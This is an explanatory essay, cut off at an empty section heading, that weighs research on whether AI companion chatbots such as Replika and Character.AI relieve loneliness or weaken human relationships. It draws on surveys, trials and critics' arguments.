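# How AI Companions Affect Social Connection and What People Learn from One Another

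## What AI companions are and how people use them

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for company, affection or emotional support. A chatbot is a program that converses in text or speech, and nearly all current ones run on large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text how to continue a piece of writing. The word "companion" describes how a program is used, so the same chatbot is a companion when it talks its user through a break-up but not when it drafts a cover letter.

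Some companies build and sell chatbots specifically as companions. These apps include Replika, Character.AI, Kindroid and Nomi.ai. Replika gives each user one persona, which is a friend on the free tier and can be a partner, spouse or mentor for those who pay. Character.AI offers many personas, including fictional characters, romantic partners, mentors, therapists and characters that users write themselves. People also use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok as companions, often after first using them for homework or office work.

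*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) compares two companion apps, Character.AI and Replika, with GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. When users disclosed inner distress, GPT-4.1 was about 25 percentage points more likely than Character.AI to give practical support, and about 30 points more likely than Replika. When users asked outright for help, the three did not differ measurably.

Users keep to the categories less strictly. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, asked Character.AI users to describe their relationship with the chatbot in their own words. Of those still using it a year later, 44% had initially described it as a tool, assistant or system, 40% as a supportive companion, and only 3% as a romantic or intimate partner.

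People became attached to chatbots long before modern language models. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum created ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning whatever the user typed into a question or a prompt to continue. Users said they felt understood, even though the program had no understanding. Replika launched in November 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and had 2 million users within about two months. By 2025 it had more than 40 million.

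### An ordinary exchange

Suppose a woman has made a mistake at work and is lying awake worrying about it at two in the morning. She opens an AI companion app and types three sentences. Within seconds the app replies with sympathy, restates her worry and asks what her manager actually said. Over the next twenty minutes she repeats the same fear four times, and the fourth reply is as patient as the first. She puts the phone down mid-conversation and falls asleep. The next evening, the app begins by asking how her meeting went.

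The scene is invented but close to what users report. For *Interpersonalized Affordances*, Eom and Renner (2026) interviewed 20 people recruited from Reddit forums about AI companions. One talked to a companion at 2 a.m. about anxieties too repetitive to bring to friends. Another complained that therapists are "not there when you are actually having your issues", such as just after a mistake at work, while ChatGPT was always there.

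A human friend might have said much the same things. The most obvious difference is availability, since few friends answer within seconds at two in the morning.

A language model does not by itself carry anything over from one conversation to the next, so developers have to add a form of memory. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had a second model summarise each conversation and added the summaries to the chatbot's instructions. The companion can then seem to remember a meeting the user mentioned earlier, when it is drawing on these notes.

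Users don't have to give a chatbot anything in return. A friend who takes a late-night call is tired, has a job too, and may want the same favour next month. A chatbot mentions a bad day of its own only if someone has scripted a persona that does so, and the user can ignore it without consequence. Eom and Renner's definition of AI companions includes that users experience them as free of the reciprocal demands of human relationships.

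Users can also leave an AI companion easily, and they are the only ones who might be hurt by it. The woman who fell asleep mid-conversation doesn't owe her companion an apology. When Zhang and colleagues reached 439 Character.AI users a second time, 108 had stopped using it, and none of them had to explain why to the character.

### How many people use them

In spring 2025 Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 UK adults, chosen to mirror the census, before enrolling them in a trial. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. Younger people and those who used AI heavily for other things were more likely to have done so, and the odds fell by about 2% with each year of age.

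Among people who reported some companionship use, 68% had used a general-purpose chatbot in this way and 5% had used a dedicated companion app. Both percentages exclude adults who reported no companionship use, according to a chart caption in the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, which presents the same survey. Users of companion apps would then make up about 2% of all the adults in the sample.

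The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) found a similar pattern in a later survey of 2,000 British adults, conducted in December 2025. Among regular users of language models, 31% used them for personal and emotional support, and a quarter used them at least occasionally for meaningful conversation. Only a small minority talked to characters on companion apps.

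American figures are lower. In Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), from a survey that February, 10% of US adults said they ever used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) splits the same answers by age:

| Age | Emotional support or advice | Companionship |
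|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 20% | 7% |
| 30–49 | 13% | 6% |
| 50–64 | 4% | 2% |
| 65 and over | 2% | 1% |

The British and American surveys asked different questions, so their results don't show that Britons confide in AI three times as often as Americans. The British question combined companionship, social interaction and emotional support, while Pew asked about support and companionship separately. Someone who had only chatted to an AI for the sake of it could answer yes to the British question and no to both of Pew's.

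Estimates vary far more for teenagers. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), by the American advocacy group Common Sense Media, is the source of the most quoted figure, that 72% of US teenagers had used an AI companion at least once. It also found that 52% used one at least a few times a month and 13% daily. A few months later, *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reported a Pew survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, in which 12% had ever used a chatbot for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation.

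Estimates of how many teenagers use AI companions differ mostly because of how "companion" is defined. Perez (2025), in *72% of U.S. teens have used AI companions, study finds*, pointed out that Common Sense Media's definition could include ChatGPT or Claude as well as Replika, because people can use general chatbots for personal conversations too. With this broad definition, Common Sense Media counted 72% of teenagers as having used companions, more than the 64% in Pew's survey who had used chatbots for anything at all. In the Common Sense Media survey, 33% used companions for social interaction and relationships, which is closer to what most people would understand by the term.

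Usage figures for individual products are also evidence against the high number. According to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*, which covers an earlier Pew report, 59% of US teenagers had used ChatGPT and 9% had used Character.AI. These figures count use for any purpose.

Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of those who used AI, 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, including 29% of those aged 9 to 12 and 48% of those aged 16 and 17. About 13% of AI users did so at least weekly. But when asked whom they would turn to first about their feelings, 56% of all the children chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot.

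Surveys that ask the broadest questions produce the most alarming headlines. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports on a survey of 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 by the JED Foundation, a mental health group. Nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and "as companions, or when they are stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed". One 15-year-old told NPR that he was so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. He fits that description, though he may not think of ChatGPT as a companion. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) is broader still. It counts everyone who has used "an AI chatbot or companion" without separating the two, so its figure of 73% at age 13 shows how widely chatbots are used but gives little information about how many children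 use them for company.

Pew's 12% is the best estimate of the share of US teenagers who have deliberately sought emotional support from a chatbot. Common Sense Media's figure of 37%, which covers young AI users, is a reasonable upper estimate of the share who have ever brought up something personal with one.

The number of people who use a general-purpose chatbot for emotional support doesn't show how much of its use is emotional, because one person may send a single sad message a year and another hundreds a week. Public posts offer an indirect measure. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), an analysis of Reddit's ChatGPT forum, posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy grew from 0.7% of the total in January 2023 to 3.0%. Posts expressing attachment or companionship grew from 0.6% to 3.8% in April 2025. People are less likely to post about routine uses, such as writing spreadsheet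 formulas, so the emotional share of actual conversations could well be smaller, though this bias doesn't explain the growth as easily.

### Loneliness and social isolation

Loneliness is the painful feeling of having less or poorer human connection than one wants. Social isolation is having little contact with other people, and someone can be isolated without being lonely, as a contented hermit is. One of Eom and Renner's interviewees was lonely without being isolated. Recently divorced, this person dealt with over a hundred people a day at work but lacked deeper conversation, and turned to an AI companion for it.

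The standard measure of loneliness is the UCLA Loneliness Scale. Respondents rate how often statements such as "I lack companionship", "I feel left out" and "People are around me but not with me" apply to them, from never to often. Total scores on the eight-item version range from 8 to 32. None of its items uses the word "lonely", which helps with people who would rather not admit to being lonely.

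Researchers measure isolation by counting things such as the meals someone ate alone in the past week or the hours they spent with others. Zhang and colleagues recorded the time people spent with others in person. The six-item Lubben scale measures how many relatives and friends a person hears from at least once a month, could call on for help, or feels able to talk to about private matters.

A chatbot could change one of these measures without changing the other. After a month of evening conversations with a chatbot, someone might feel less lonely but see the same number of people as before, or fewer. Studies that record only feelings would miss whether the person saw more or fewer people. Kirk and colleagues used both scales, then combined most of the items into a single score for "social health", which simplifies the statistics but hides which measure changed.

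### How to read the studies

Most of the figures so far come from surveys that questioned people only once, which can show that two things occur together but can't easily show why. In the 2026 survey by Common Sense Media, 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than monthly or never. Heavy use may have made children lonely, lonely children may have turned to chatbots, or something else, such as a recent move to a new school, may have led to both. The organisation says its data cannot show which explanation is right.

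A longitudinal study measures the same people two or more times, which at least shows what came first. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. With two measurements, researchers can check whether people who used the chatbot heavily at the start later fared worse than people who started out equally well but used it less. But nearly two-thirds of the original group did not return, and they may have differed from those who did. Something the study didn't measure, such as a bereavement, can also both increase chatbot use and lower well-being.

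Randomised trials deal with unmeasured causes by assigning people to conditions by chance. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average, even in things nobody measured, such as bereavements. If the groups differ at the end by more than chance would explain, the treatment caused the difference. What a trial can show depends heavily on what the comparison group did. The UK trial assigned people to warmer or colder versions of one chatbot, so its randomised comparison cannot show how either version compares with no chatbot. Trials also tend to be short, and a participant paid to chat for ten minutes a day differs considerably from a person who has chosen to do it for three hours.

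Results usually come in standard deviations, because a two-point change on one questionnaire means nothing beside a two-point change on another. The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. To get the effect size, researchers divide the difference between the groups by it:

$$\text{effect size} = \frac{\text{average of group A} - \text{average of group B}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

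If loneliness scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and a month with a chatbot leaves people 1 point less lonely than the comparison group, the effect is 0.2 standard deviations. If the scores also follow a bell curve, the average chatbot user is now less lonely than about 58% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Longitudinal studies often report a related number, which is how many standard deviations one measure shifts when another is one standard deviation higher.

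Many effects in this field are smaller than 0.2 standard deviations. In the UK trial, people who spent the month discussing emotional matters with the chatbot ended 0.06 standard deviations lower on emotional health than people who debated politics with it (plausible range 0.01 to 0.11). A drop of that size would move someone in the middle of a group of 100 down about two places. These figures are averages, though, and an average near zero can mean that a treatment affects no one or that it helps some people and harms others.

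## The case that AI companions help lonely people

Eugenia Kuyda, the founder of Replika, says that relationships with the app, including romantic ones, are important to many of its users. *Replika in the Metaverse* recounts a BBC Radio 4 interview in which she gave the example of disabled people who need a connection. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues that most people want more friends than they have and that AI can provide some of the companionship they lack. Outside the industry, the psychologists Michael Inzlicht and Paul Bloom have argued that a chatbot's expressions of empathy can benefit people whether or not it feels anything. Julian De Freitas, who teaches marketing at Harvard Business School, has run experiments in which talking to a chatbot left people less lonely.

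The case rests on four claims. The first is that talking to an AI companion relieves loneliness in the moment. This claim has the best evidence, because De Freitas tested it in randomised trials. The second is that some of the people who get this relief have nobody else to talk to. The third is that a chatbot is a safe place to admit something, or to rehearse a hard conversation before having it with a person. The fourth is that much of the alarm about companions repeats what people once said about older media.

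### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

De Freitas became interested in whether AI companions reduce loneliness in 2022, while working on a business-school case study about Replika. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, the company's investors told him that one of the app's main attractions was that it made users less lonely. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues tested this in six studies in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024). The version published in the *Journal of Consumer Research* (2026) has five studies, because it omits the first and replaces the last.

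In the first two studies, the researchers used a language model to find mentions of loneliness in what users had written. On Cleverbot, an older chatbot, about 5% of 3,201 conversations mentioned loneliness, and these lasted 34 minutes on average, compared with 18 minutes for the others. In Apple's App Store, 19.5% of Replika's reviews mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT's. Replika reviewers who mentioned it gave the app 4.7 stars on average, and the rest gave it 4.0. These ratings fit the idea that Replika helps lonely people, but people who tried it, felt no better and deleted it may never have written a review.

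For the first experiment, in April 2023, the researchers recruited 601 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. They assigned participants, largely at random, to one of five 15-minute activities. Some chatted with "Jessie", a talkative persona running on a version of GPT-3, and knew that Jessie was an AI. Others chatted with Jessie after being told that Jessie was human. The rest chatted with another participant, watched YouTube, or sat alone with their thoughts. Everyone answered three questions from the UCLA Loneliness Scale before and after, on a 100-point scale. The effect size here is each group's fall in loneliness divided by the spread of its scores, so a negative value means that the group became lonelier.

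| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | 0.25 |
| Chatbot posing as a human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | 0.30 |
| Another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | 0.24 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | 0.11 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | −0.15 |

People who talked to the chatbot and people who talked to a human both ended about 7 points less lonely. But the human was another Mechanical Turk worker whom the software had picked within the previous minute. The chatbot therefore matched a typed conversation with a stranger, which is much easier to match than an evening with a friend. With about 50 people in each group, the study could also have missed a real difference of several points.

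Summaries of the paper make the YouTube result sound stronger than it is. Loneliness fell by 3 points among people who watched videos, and chance alone would produce a change that large about 6% of the time, just over the usual 5% cut-off. A larger group might have shown that videos help too. The researchers also excluded 305 of their 601 recruits for wrongly answering a question about what they had just been asked, although they report the same pattern with those people included.

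Before the 15 minutes began, participants predicted how lonely and disconnected they would feel afterwards. Those about to talk to the chatbot predicted 43.6 on average and then reported 34.5. Those about to talk to a person predicted more accurately, expecting 36.3 and reporting 32.9. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people who would benefit from an AI companion may never try one because they expect so little of it. That may be true, but the YouTube group overestimated by almost as much, predicting 45.1 and reporting 36.8, so at least part of the error doesn't seem to be specific to chatbots.

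### A week of conversations

In April 2024 the researchers ran a longer trial with GPT-4, a more capable model. Jessie could now remember earlier conversations and checked in when a user had been silent for two minutes. Of the 922 people in the final analysis, 314 talked to Jessie for 15 minutes a day for seven days and 362 only rated their loneliness once a day. The other 246 never used the chatbot but predicted how a week of talking to it would go.

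Over the week, chatbot users' loneliness averaged 36.6 before a conversation and 30.7 after it, a drop of 0.20 standard deviations. The drop was largest on the first day and roughly steady after that. After their conversations, users were also about 5 points less lonely than the comparison group, a difference that was statistically significant on four of the seven days. The predictors again underestimated the drop, expecting an average of 4.4 points when it was 5.9.

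In an essay on the research for To Vima, *Can AI make us less lonely?*, De Freitas gives the week's improvement as 16 percentage points. The improvement was actually 5.9 points, or 16% of the starting level.

The trial's main weakness is its comparison group. Its members spent 1.4 minutes a day on the study, while the chatbot users spent nearly 20, so the trial can't separate the effect of Jessie from the effect of spending that long on any pleasant activity. More of the chatbot users also dropped out (23% against 14%), though the results held when the researchers included the dropouts in the analysis.

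### Feeling heard

De Freitas and colleagues think companions help lonely people because users feel heard, meaning that they sense attention, empathy and respect from the companion. To test this, they had 1,381 people each spend 15 minutes with one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4 with different instructions. The first, Jessie, was caring. The second would help with any topic, but formally and without emotion. The third would only do basic arithmetic, unit conversions and grammar.

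Jessie lowered loneliness by 8.7 points and the assistant by 2.1, while the limited chatbot left it about the same. People afterwards rated how far they felt heard, on items such as "The chatbot put itself in my shoes", and gave Jessie 71 out of 100, the assistant 25 and the limited chatbot 12. The researchers estimated that feeling heard accounted for about 6 points of Jessie's advantage over the assistant, and that in each comparison it mattered more than twice as much as how competent the chatbot seemed.

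The trial shows that a caring manner relieves loneliness better than a cold one, since participants were randomly assigned to one or the other. The evidence that feeling heard explains the difference is weaker. People rated how heard they felt and how lonely they were at the same time, after the conversation, so someone whose mood had lifted for another reason might have reported feeling both more heard by Jessie and less lonely. The assistant was also colder than the ChatGPT most people know, displaying "Processing your request, please wait" while it composed a reply. The gap between a companion app and an ordinary general-purpose chatbot is therefore probably smaller than 6.6 points.

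In all these experiments, people answered questions about loneliness before they chatted, which might have led them to report the improvement they thought the researchers wanted. So in the working paper's last study, 713 people rated their loneliness only at the end. Those who had talked to Jessie averaged 25.6, and those who had used the limited chatbot averaged 36.9. In the previous experiment, the limited chatbot had raised loneliness by only half a point, which suggests that the gap wasn't mainly due to people feeling worse after 15 minutes with a program that refuses nearly everything.

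The journal version adds evidence against two simpler explanations, that users feel better because they have put their troubles into words or because the chat has distracted them. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), an account of a seminar by De Freitas, says that chatting relieved loneliness more than writing in a journal or watching YouTube did, and that the loneliest people, whom the apps are supposed to help, gained most. They might have improved somewhat without the chat, because people who rate themselves unusually lonely at one moment tend to give a more ordinary rating at the next, whatever they do in between.

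### Whether momentary relief is worth having

One objection is that feeling less lonely for a moment is different from having people in one's life. The week-long trial gives this objection some support. Loneliness fell by about 0.9 points a day among chatbot users and 1.4 in the comparison group, and De Freitas and colleagues attribute the decline in both groups to the daily check-ins. There is therefore no sign that the relief from each conversation accumulated over the week. The abstract of the journal version accordingly describes "momentary reductions in loneliness".

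Defenders reasonably reply that one conversation with a human stranger doesn't cure loneliness either, yet people still consider such conversations worthwhile. A companion can help someone lying awake at two in the morning feel less alone until she falls asleep. The relief also returned every day and didn't shrink after the first day, so people were not growing used to it, at least within a week. If loneliness hurts, an hour of feeling less lonely is a benefit in itself.

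Some evidence also suggests that the benefits can last for months. PsyPost describes a study in which one group talked to Replika while a control group had access to counselling and attended events on psychological health. The two groups started out equally lonely, but the Replika group was less lonely and less socially anxious after one, three and five months. However, participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected their answers. Other trials have had less favourable results. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC News, 2026) reports one in which two weeks with a chatbot helped new students no more than writing a sentence a day in a journal.

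The reply supports the claim that companions relieve loneliness for a while, but it doesn't establish that they reduce lasting loneliness. Over longer periods, the comparison with a stranger makes companions look better than they should, because a stranger may become a friend and, as *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out, can also lead to a wider circle of people. Stefano Puntoni, one of De Freitas's co-authors, told Knowledge at Wharton that chatbots could be "a useful element of an answer" to loneliness, but wondered whether people might become so comfortable with them that they stopped looking for human company.

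### People with nobody else

The worry that AI companions replace human contact applies least to people who have no human company to give up. A companion may replace a call to a woman's sister if she would otherwise have phoned her. But if she would otherwise sit alone, the companion should be compared with being alone, and in De Freitas's first experiment, people who sat alone for 15 minutes grew lonelier by 5 points.

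In a 2025 *New Yorker* essay, excerpted in ISPR's *AI is about to solve loneliness. That's a problem*, Bloom wonders whether fellow academics who reject artificial empathy outright lack empathy for the people it could help most. Someone with a spouse, colleagues and a busy schedule loses little by rejecting AI companions.

In *Assessing the Topics and Motivating Factors Behind Human-Social Chatbot Interactions*, researchers asked 59 Replika users why they had started using the chatbot. Fourteen wanted relief from loneliness, often because they had few chances to see people or were too frightened to. One had been alone in hospital. Four others had a physical health problem that kept them from getting around.

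Zuckerberg applies the argument to nearly everyone. In April 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants something like 15. He gave no source for either number, and his company has a commercial interest in filling the gap. He thinks contact in person is better when people can get it, and that AI probably won't replace it. He also thinks the stigma around AI friends will fade as people find words for what they get from them. He believes more generally that people know what is valuable in their own lives, so a designer who thinks a popular use is bad for them is usually wrong. Patel wasn't sure, and doubted that TikTok users would say they were happy with the time they spend on it.

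The argument that lonely people have no alternative to AI companions is strong for someone who is housebound but weak for someone sociable, so it can't justify companions in general. Even isolated people may not benefit. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* describes research in which heavy use was associated with lower well-being among people with few human contacts, although this may be because those who feel worst chat the most.

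Public bodies have taken the argument most seriously for older people who live alone. In 2022 New York State's Office for the Aging began giving older residents ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot made by Intuition Robotics that starts conversations unprompted. A year later the agency announced that loneliness among users had fallen by 95%. No trial of a companion has found a drop close to that size, and the figure makes more sense as the share of users who said they felt less lonely. The agency was assessing its own programme and had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how the same people would have fared with an alternative such as a weekly phone call. Earlier research on technology for lonely people is mixed. De Freitas and colleagues cite reviews that found no reliable benefit from robot pets, along with more promising studies of older adults.

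### Students on Replika

The most striking testimony comes from a survey done in late 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for more than a month, and reported the results in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*. At the time, Replika combined a language model with replies that clinical psychologists had scripted, and it referred users who mentioned suicide to crisis lines.

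On a standard scale, 90% of the students were lonely, and 43% were severely or very severely lonely. Yet 90% also felt they had at least medium support from others. In response to open questions about their experience, half described Replika as a friend or companion. They valued its availability and conversation, and that it didn't judge them. About 18% described something like therapy, and 24% said Replika had changed how they thought or behaved. About 37% reported no benefit.

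Thirty students, or 3%, wrote without being asked that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One thought Replika had "almost certainly" been solely responsible for this on at least one occasion.

Maples and colleagues also looked for evidence on whether time with the app replaces time with people. Outside the group of thirty, 23% of students said that Replika had stimulated their human relationships and 8% said that it had displaced them. The other 69% said nothing either way, so the ratio of roughly three to one is based on fewer than a third of the answers.

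The survey relied on users' own accounts, collected once, with no comparison group. The researchers required a month's use, which excluded people who had tried Replika and quit sooner. They recruited participants from the app's own user list and gave each a $20 gift card. The 3% figure therefore can't tell us how many suicides companions prevent, and the survey could not have counted anyone who died after a chatbot made them worse. But the thirty unprompted accounts show that some people in great distress felt able to turn to a chatbot and believed it had helped, which is a reason to be careful about taking companions away from people who rely on them.

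### A safe place to confide and rehearse

*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which people disclosed more to a virtual character than to a person because they worried less about being judged. It also cites an experiment in which people who had confided in a chatbot felt as good afterwards as people who had confided in a human.

The paper, which Bloom co-wrote, considers only how a machine's words leave the recipient feeling, not whether the machine can have empathy. Human empathy has known faults: people tire of giving it, hold it back from strangers and give it more readily to their own ethnic, racial or religious group. When the authors tried ChatGPT with prompts modelled on classic experiments, they found none of these faults. They also cite a study in which health professionals compared answers to medical questions on Reddit and preferred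 ChatGPT's bedside manner to that of doctors. They acknowledge that those professionals were onlookers and that a patient might feel differently about the same words. De Freitas's feeling-heard experiment has since partly addressed this limitation, because its participants judged replies to their own messages.

Confiding in a chatbot can also prepare people for a conversation with someone else. Zuckerberg told Patel that one of the main things people do with Meta AI is talk through a difficult conversation they need to have, such as with a girlfriend or a boss. A few of the 59 Replika users had similar hopes, including an 18-year-old who wanted to become more confident. One student in the Maples survey wrote that Replika's advice helped with stress in a current relationship. This use is the most attractive part of the favourable case because the chatbot is a step towards other people. But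 these are users' hopes and impressions, and none of them shows that practice made the real conversation go better.

Inzlicht and colleagues concede that hiding that a machine is speaking would be manipulative, that companies could exploit users' trust, and that unconditional sympathy could encourage selfish or harmful behaviour. They also concede that people who get used to tireless empathy might come to resent the limited empathy that humans offer. In *The Anti-Anti Approach*, Inzlicht (2024) later explained that the paper was meant less to promote AI than to defend it against criticism he thought was mistaken.

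### The comparison with earlier alarms

Inzlicht and his co-author Daryl Cameron suspect that some of this criticism is a moral panic like the one that greeted the telephone. In their view, people expect each new medium to be the one that really does ruin human contact, and AI companions are the latest example.

Research by Inzlicht and others offers this case some support, because it suggests that many people who object to AI companions may not be responding to evidence about loneliness. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes their findings from 69,890 news headlines, in which moral language about AI was about as common as it was for vaccines and genetically modified food, and rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. In surveys of Americans, most opponents of AI said their view wouldn't change even if AI proved safe and beneficial. Attitudes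 to AI art, legal tools, chatbots and romantic companions also tended to go together, as if people were judging AI as a whole.

This explains why some people object but doesn't settle whether they are right, since people can hold correct views for bad reasons. The telephone also differs from an AI companion in the most important respect here, because it connects the user to another person. Inzlicht admits that the analogy is imperfect.

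Bloom's version of the argument is more useful because it doesn't depend on the critics' motives. He told Nautilus that whether chatbots are more dangerous than human therapists is an empirical question. He also said that when chatbots cause rare disasters, as vaccines and self-driving cars can, we should weigh the harms against the benefits before shutting anything down. Neither he nor Inzlicht thinks the benefits settle the question. They wrote a 2026 article with Emily Zohar titled "Against frictionless AI", which is on the reading list for the podcast episode *The Moral Dilemmas of AI with Michael Inzlicht*.

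## The case that an always agreeable companion weakens human ties

Two of the psychologists who defended artificial empathy in 2024 have since warned about its drawbacks. In *Against frictionless AI*, Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026) accept that chatbots can relieve loneliness and call this genuine progress. But they worry that companions also remove friction, meaning the delays, disagreements, refusals and demands that come with dealing with another person. Friends contradict us, disappoint us and need us at inconvenient times. Zohar and colleagues think people learn from this friction, and that a companion that agrees with nearly everything takes away both the discomfort and the chance to learn from it.

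Sherry Turkle, a sociologist and clinical psychologist at MIT, reached a similar view by studying earlier machines, from Tamagotchis to robot seals for the elderly. In *Reclaiming Conversation in the Age of AI*, she recalls showing ChatGPT's new voice to her classmates at a college reunion in June 2024. She spent the rest of her talk arguing that chatbots cannot know or hear anyone, but over the next few days her classmates asked her to help them put the voice on their phones.

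Turkle's basic objection is that a chatbot has no stake in the conversation. In *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What's the harm?* (Laine Perfas, 2026), an interview about her book *Artificial Intimacy*, she calls a chatbot's use of the first person its "original sin", because there is nobody there to care about the user. This objection is to what a companion is and doesn't by itself imply that anyone will be worse off, so Bloom and Inzlicht could fully accept it and still recommend companions for the comfort they provide.

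Critics also make four testable claims about companions' effects. They say companions make users dependent, lead them to spend less time with other people and confide less in them, help users avoid encounters they fear, and keep users from learning what difficult people teach. Critics often treat these claims as one, but each has a different weakness.

### A quarrel in a shared flat

Suppose a shy student shares a flat with a classmate. One evening she tells him that he never cleans the kitchen. He calls her controlling and goes to his room, and they don't speak for days.

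Suppose a man quarrels with his flatmate and describes the quarrel to an AI companion that night. It replies that he deserves to feel comfortable in his own home, and he feels better and falls asleep. He does the same on the next two nights. His flatmate has been washing his pans for a month, but he doesn't know this, and the companion can't tell him because it has only what he has typed to go on.

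### Dependence

People tend to repeat what rewards them, and they form the habit faster when the reward comes immediately, every time and with little effort. A companion's sympathy is that kind of reward. In the Harvard Gazette's *Why virtual isn't actual, especially when it comes to friends* (2023), Turkle reports that part of the attraction for users is having a friend who brings no friction and no fear of being left behind. If habits do form this way and a companion's sympathy is such a reward, each comforting conversation makes the next one more likely, until the user turns to the companion automatically and feels uneasy without it.

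The student first opened the app after a quarrel with his flatmate. By the third week, he opens it even after a dull lecture. He could ring his brother, but his brother might not pick up, or might take the flatmate's side. The app always gives a sympathetic answer, so he gradually stops trying his brother first.

Turkle calls social media the "gateway drug" to conversations with machines, and some users also compare their AI relationships to a drug. For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Participants said the relationship felt like a drug they could not quit, but they also said it improved their well-being and eased symptoms of mental illness.

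The weakest step in this argument is from habit to dependence. Emotional dependence means needing the chatbot to feel all right, and behavioural addiction means using it compulsively despite harm to one's life. A strong habit needn't become either. Phoning one's mother every evening, for example, is a rewarding habit that is usually no cause for concern. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The reviewers accepted that people form meaningful bonds with these machines, but found that the studies did not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

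The reliability of a companion's rewards also makes it less like a slot machine than talk of addiction suggests. In classic conditioning experiments, animals that had received food only some of the time kept responding for longer after the food stopped than animals that had received it every time. By that standard, a habit built on perfectly dependable sympathy should form easily but fade fairly quickly once the sympathy stops. This offers users little protection while the app still works.

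### Displacement

Friendships grow through time together and through what friends tell each other, and critics argue that AI companions can weaken friendships by reducing both. An hour spent with a companion can't be spent with friends. Critics also think that someone who has already told a companion about their day and received sympathy has less reason to tell a friend.

The student now types to the companion for forty minutes a night. He used to spend some of that time on the phone to his brother, who would have wanted to hear about the quarrel and might have brought up one of his own. When his brother asks how the flat is, the student says it's fine. They have less to talk about, though neither decided to be less close.

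The displacement argument is weakest in assuming that time with a companion comes out of time with other people, since it may instead replace television, scrolling or lying awake. Confidences are even less limited than time, since people often tell several friends the same news, and telling it once can make it easier to tell again. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether companions reduce the time people spend with each other. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a large French trial which found that people assigned to chat with an AI spent less time with friends and family in person.

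#### Loneliness as a signal

Companions could also weaken friendships by making people less inclined to seek company, even when using them takes no time away from friends. *A bridge, not a destination*, a study of public views on AI therapy, quotes some YouTube commenters who feared that AI would help just enough to stop people looking for something better.

Bloom (2025), in *A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That's a Problem*, explains this worry using the neuroscientist John Cacioppo's account of loneliness as a biological signal like hunger, thirst or pain. Just as hunger makes an animal look for food, loneliness prompts people to text a friend, accept an invitation or try harder with those already around them. It can also make them ask what they are doing to drive others away, which is why Bloom calls it "corrective feedback". If a companion relieves the pain without ending the isolation,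 the person loses a reason to change.

Bloom compares this with boredom, which phones have nearly eliminated. Boredom used to push people to try or make something new, though nobody misses it. He likens relieving it with word games to satisfying hunger with sweets.

A student who might have knocked on his flatmate's door after three lonely nights can put up with the silence for a month if he has a sympathetic chat with an AI companion every evening.

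The comparison between loneliness and hunger is persuasive, but the relief in De Freitas's week-long trial did not build up from day to day, and loneliness that keeps returning can still prompt someone to seek company. However, it would be weakest just after a chat, which for the student is in the evening, when his flatmate is home.

Loneliness also doesn't always push people towards others. Cacioppo and his colleague Louise Hawkley argued that people who stay lonely become watchful for signs of rejection, which can make them defensive and harder to befriend. A little less pain might make it easier for them to approach people. Bloom makes an exception for those who cannot act on the signal, especially some elderly or cognitively impaired people, because their loneliness is needless suffering. That exception doesn't cover the student, who can act on the signal but is afraid to.

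### Avoiding a feared conversation

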